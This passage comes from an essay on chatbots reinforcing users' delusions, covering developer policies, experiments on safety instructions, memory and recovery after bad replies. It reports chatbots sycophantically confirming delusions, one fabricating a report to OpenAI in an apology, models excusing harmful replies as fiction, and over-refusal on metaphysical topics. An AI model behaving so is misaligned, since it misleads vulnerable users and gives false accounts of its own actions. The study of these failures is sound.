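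The two documents would usually lead to the same reply, though they exempt fiction in different ways. OpenAI's lets users switch off the objectivity requirement but not the rule on delusions, while Anthropic's exemption depends largely on whether the words are sincere. Under both, the model has to infer from the text what the user believes, and Moore and colleagues' human readers often disagreed about how to label such messages.

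Both documents also describe intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented tests of how well they do. Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 38% of personal guidance conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, in a passage Willison quotes from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*.

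### A prophet who addresses the author

Suppose a novelist has spent two months writing a book about a desert prophet with a chatbot. The novelist asks it for the next sermon. Halfway through, the prophet stops preaching to her followers and tells the novelist, by name, "You did not invent me. You remembered me."

This is a respectable device. In Miguel de Unamuno's novel *Niebla* (1914), the hero visits the author to argue about his own death. If the novelist asked for a scene like this, the chatbot should write it as well as it can.

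If the novelist did not ask for the prophet to address them, the chatbot has made a claim about a real person inside a story. Without stopping the story, it could add a note in its own voice after the sermon, saying that it had the prophet speak to the novelist and can remove the passage. The note takes five seconds to read and stays in the text that every later reply continues.

The novelist's next message is better evidence of whether they still treat the book as fiction. "Ha, keep that" suggests that they do. "How did she know about my father?" is a question about the real world, and it probably has an ordinary answer, such as that the novelist mentioned him in chapter three or that the memory feature carried over a mention of him from another chat. The chatbot should give that answer in its own voice, because answering as the prophet would accept that she knows things. It should also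 use its own voice if the novelist asks whether to leave a job.

"What does she want from me?" is harder to judge, because a novelist might ask it about the plot. The chatbot could reasonably ask whether the question is for the book or for the novelist. Asking this after every strange paragraph would put people off writing fiction with the chatbot, so it is better to ask when the novelist could act on the answer outside the book.

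An exemption for fiction depends on the model's judgement of what is fiction, and a model can misjudge this even with good rules. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning of the large Qwen model and found that it frequently justified harmful replies as creative writing, metaphor or role-play.

### Breaks, routing and retraining

In August 2025 OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion (Landymore, *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Missed Signs of Delusions in Users*). ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions. There seems to be no published test of these reminders. A break might help a user who hasn't slept get to bed, but the user's theory will still be in the context window when they resume the chat.

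By that autumn, ChatGPT had a router that passed sensitive parts of a conversation, such as signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and began routing such messages to it from other non-reasoning models, because it now handled them as well as the reasoning model did. DelusionEval later found little benefit from reasoning itself, so any gain from routing probably depended on how OpenAI had trained the model that received the messages.

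More than 170 mental health experts helped with the October update. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. OpenAI defined that behaviour and measured the results itself, but the Princeton audit's before-and-after comparison of GPT-5 offers some outside support. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

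A psychiatrist and a psychologist who posed as patients found serious gaps in GPT-5, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds*. One of them claimed to be "the next Einstein" and to have discovered "Digitospirit." ChatGPT went along with it and offered to model related crypto investments. A few role-played conversations aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, but this one follows the pattern of the Brooks case on a smaller scale, including the chatbot suggesting an application the user hadn't asked for.

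In March 2026, OpenAI made a smaller change, updating GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teaser phrases such as "If you want…". Cutting such offers might slow the growth of a co-written text even if the model's assessment of the user's theory stayed the same. OpenAI gives no figures for the effect.

### Which instructions help?

A developer can also add instructions during a conversation. In 2025 Anthropic inserted a reminder into long chats with Claude, telling the model to avoid flattery and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. Some users complained that Claude turned cold or started to diagnose them.

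Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, tested several instructions of this kind in simulated conversations. They drew on 40 reported cases to create 30 fictional users, each of whom believed the AI was sentient or godlike, depended on it emotionally, or believed they had a spiritual mission. A separate model played each user for 16 turns, and the user grew more distressed until they expressed thoughts of harming themselves or others. Each delusional conversation was paired with one in which the same user became just as distressed but had no delusion. In all, the researchers produced 4,200 conversations with six models.

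With only a minimal prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. The delusion also made some models less likely to point the user to help. During the dangerous last four turns, OLMo 3 7B pointed the user to help at least once in 66% of the conversations without a delusion and in 22% of those with one.

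OLMo recognised the distress but did not reply suitably when the distress was part of a story. When the researchers had the models rate the distress before replying, the ratings were nearly the same with and without a delusion.

The researchers then tried seven additions to the minimal prompt on the four open models. The table shows how each changed the odds that a reply pointed the user to help, where 1 means no change.

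| Addition | Odds of pointing to help |
|---|---|
| Assess delusion, then write guidance for the reply | × 1.91 |
| Assess distress | × 1.88 |
| Assess distress, then write guidance | × 1.71 |
| Fixed safety instructions | × 1.71 |
| Write guidance only | × 0.81 (could be chance) |
| Summarise the conversation | × 0.61 |
| Assess delusion only | no clear effect |

These figures make the distress assessment look more effective than it was in conversations with a delusion. It cut the odds of a reply that enabled harm to 0.36 times their former level in conversations without a delusion, but left them almost unchanged in conversations with one, at about 0.97 times their former level (0.36 multiplied by a further factor of 2.69). Only the combination of assessing delusion and writing guidance significantly reduced confirmation of the delusion. Even then, the odds of pointing the user to help were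 about 0.7 times as high with a delusion as without one.

The combination also depends on the model recognising a delusion. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns, while Llama 3.1 8B flagged 62% of the turns that contained only distress. The researchers did not test the additions at scale on Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, which had almost no room for improvement, so the results are mainly useful to people who build products on small open models. The simulated user also reacted to each reply, so conversations under different instructions soon diverged.

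### Memory, fresh starts and the end of GPT-4o

The poor result for summaries may matter for memory features that rely on them. Aquilina and colleagues think that a model restates the delusion when it writes the summary, then has that summary in its instructions when it replies. This is only indirect evidence about memory features, because the experiment summarised the current conversation rather than an earlier one, but it is consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that memory profiles made several models more sycophantic. Nobody seems to have tested whether limiting memory prevents spirals.

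There is somewhat better evidence for starting a new chat, although this doesn't change what the user believes. GPT-5.4 did worse in DelusionEval with hundreds of earlier messages in its context window, and Gemini gave Brooks a sound answer in a new chat.

OpenAI's most drastic step was to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model on 13 February, along with GPT-4.1, the original GPT-5 and others. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API at that point.

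When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 a month later, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models. A cautious model can therefore take over a conversation containing three weeks of cosmology from an earlier model, all of it labeled as its own writing.

### Recovering from a bad reply

Even a careful chatbot will slip in a long enough conversation. If it handles 99 in 100 delusional messages well, the chance that it gets through 200 of them without a bad reply is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. What it does after a slip then matters a great deal. Let f be the chance that a bad reply follows a good one, and r the chance that a good reply follows a bad one. In the long run, the share of bad replies is

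f / (f + r)

With f at 1% and r at 50%, about 2% of the replies are bad. If r is only 5%, the share is 17%. A chatbot that slipped twice as often but recovered half the time would do much better than that, at about 4%. (Real chances would not stay constant, and r probably falls as bad replies pile up.)

To avoid a bad reply, a chatbot has to question what the user wrote, but to recover from one, it has to contradict its own words in a text where it has so far written as if it believed. In the logs Mehta and colleagues studied, the chatbot's consistency with itself did most to sustain the delusions. They call this consistency a double-edged sword. A model that keeps to its earlier statements is reliable only as long as those statements were sound.

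Aquilina and colleagues similarly found that in delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises went with fewer attempts to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations without a delusion, the correlation was slightly positive (0.26). They suggest that each unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the chatbot to step in later. Some of the negative correlation may arise because weak models both accept premises too readily and fail to direct users to help.

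Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model's earlier messages have no authority, and the model should not let them change how it interprets its rules. That is sensible guidance for recovery, but the messages remain in the text the model is continuing. Lu and colleagues' cap on activations might help, since it acts on the model's character instead.

Tests that start from an empty chat mostly measure whether a model avoids going wrong. To measure whether it recovers, researchers can give it a conversation that has already gone wrong, as in DelusionEval. Anthropic has used this method, called prefilling, and so have Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*.

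A sudden confession doesn't fix much, because it can contain new fabrications, such as the report to OpenAI that ChatGPT invented when it apologized to Brooks. A chatbot would help more by identifying the particular claim. For example, it could write that it made up the Chronal Constant, that nobody has measured one, and that whether time is fundamental is still an open question.

### What restraint costs

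Caution can make a chatbot cold. On a scale from 0 to 2, Aquilina and colleagues' judge scored Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71 for dismissing the user's emotions in representative delusional exchanges, and GPT-5.5 at 0.38. Both models were about equally safe, so the extra coldness doesn't seem necessary for safety. But the scores are rough because human raters agreed poorly about what counts as dismissive.

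OpenAI has kept adjusting this balance. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational on 22 January 2026, then "more measured and grounded in tone" on 10 February. Three weeks later, it released GPT-5.3 Instant, whose responses had fewer caveats and dead ends.

False alarms are harder to avoid because delusions are rare. OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for possible psychosis or mania comes to 700 in every million weekly users. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 10,000 by mistake. Novelists and religious believers would probably be overrepresented among the mistakes, since their writing most resembles delusion. Aquilina and colleagues' comparison conversations contained distress but no fiction or ordinary religion, so their experiment can't show how often the instructions would interrupt a novelist.

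DelusionEval hints that models refuse more often when the themes are metaphysical. Refusals made up 5.4% of all replies, but 18.4% of those in the windows chosen for metaphysical themes. Some of these refusals may have been right, since the windows came from people who had been harmed, but the same refusal would be a nuisance to a student of Neoplatonism.

People also become attached to particular models, as the protests over GPT-4o in August 2025 showed. In research cited by The Decoder, users who called ChatGPT a friend were more likely to form emotional attachments, which can harm them. Someone who believes that the persona is a person, like the man in the chat logs who wanted revenge for his AI girlfriend, would see a model's retirement as a death. Developers therefore have reason to give notice and explain what is happening, but hardly a reason to keep a harmful model running indefinitely.

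### Courts and attorneys general

Legal pressure grew alongside these changes. Moore and colleagues count five US congressional hearings on chatbots and mental health in 2025. That December, the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories wrote to AI companies, demanding safeguards against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". A rule about outputs would need some way to take the user's belief into account, because an auditor reading the prophet's line to the novelist could not tell from the line alone whether the novelist laughed at it or believed it.

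Brooks's suit has been grouped with other ChatGPT cases, which determines how the cases will proceed but not whether OpenAI is liable for what ChatGPT wrote to him.
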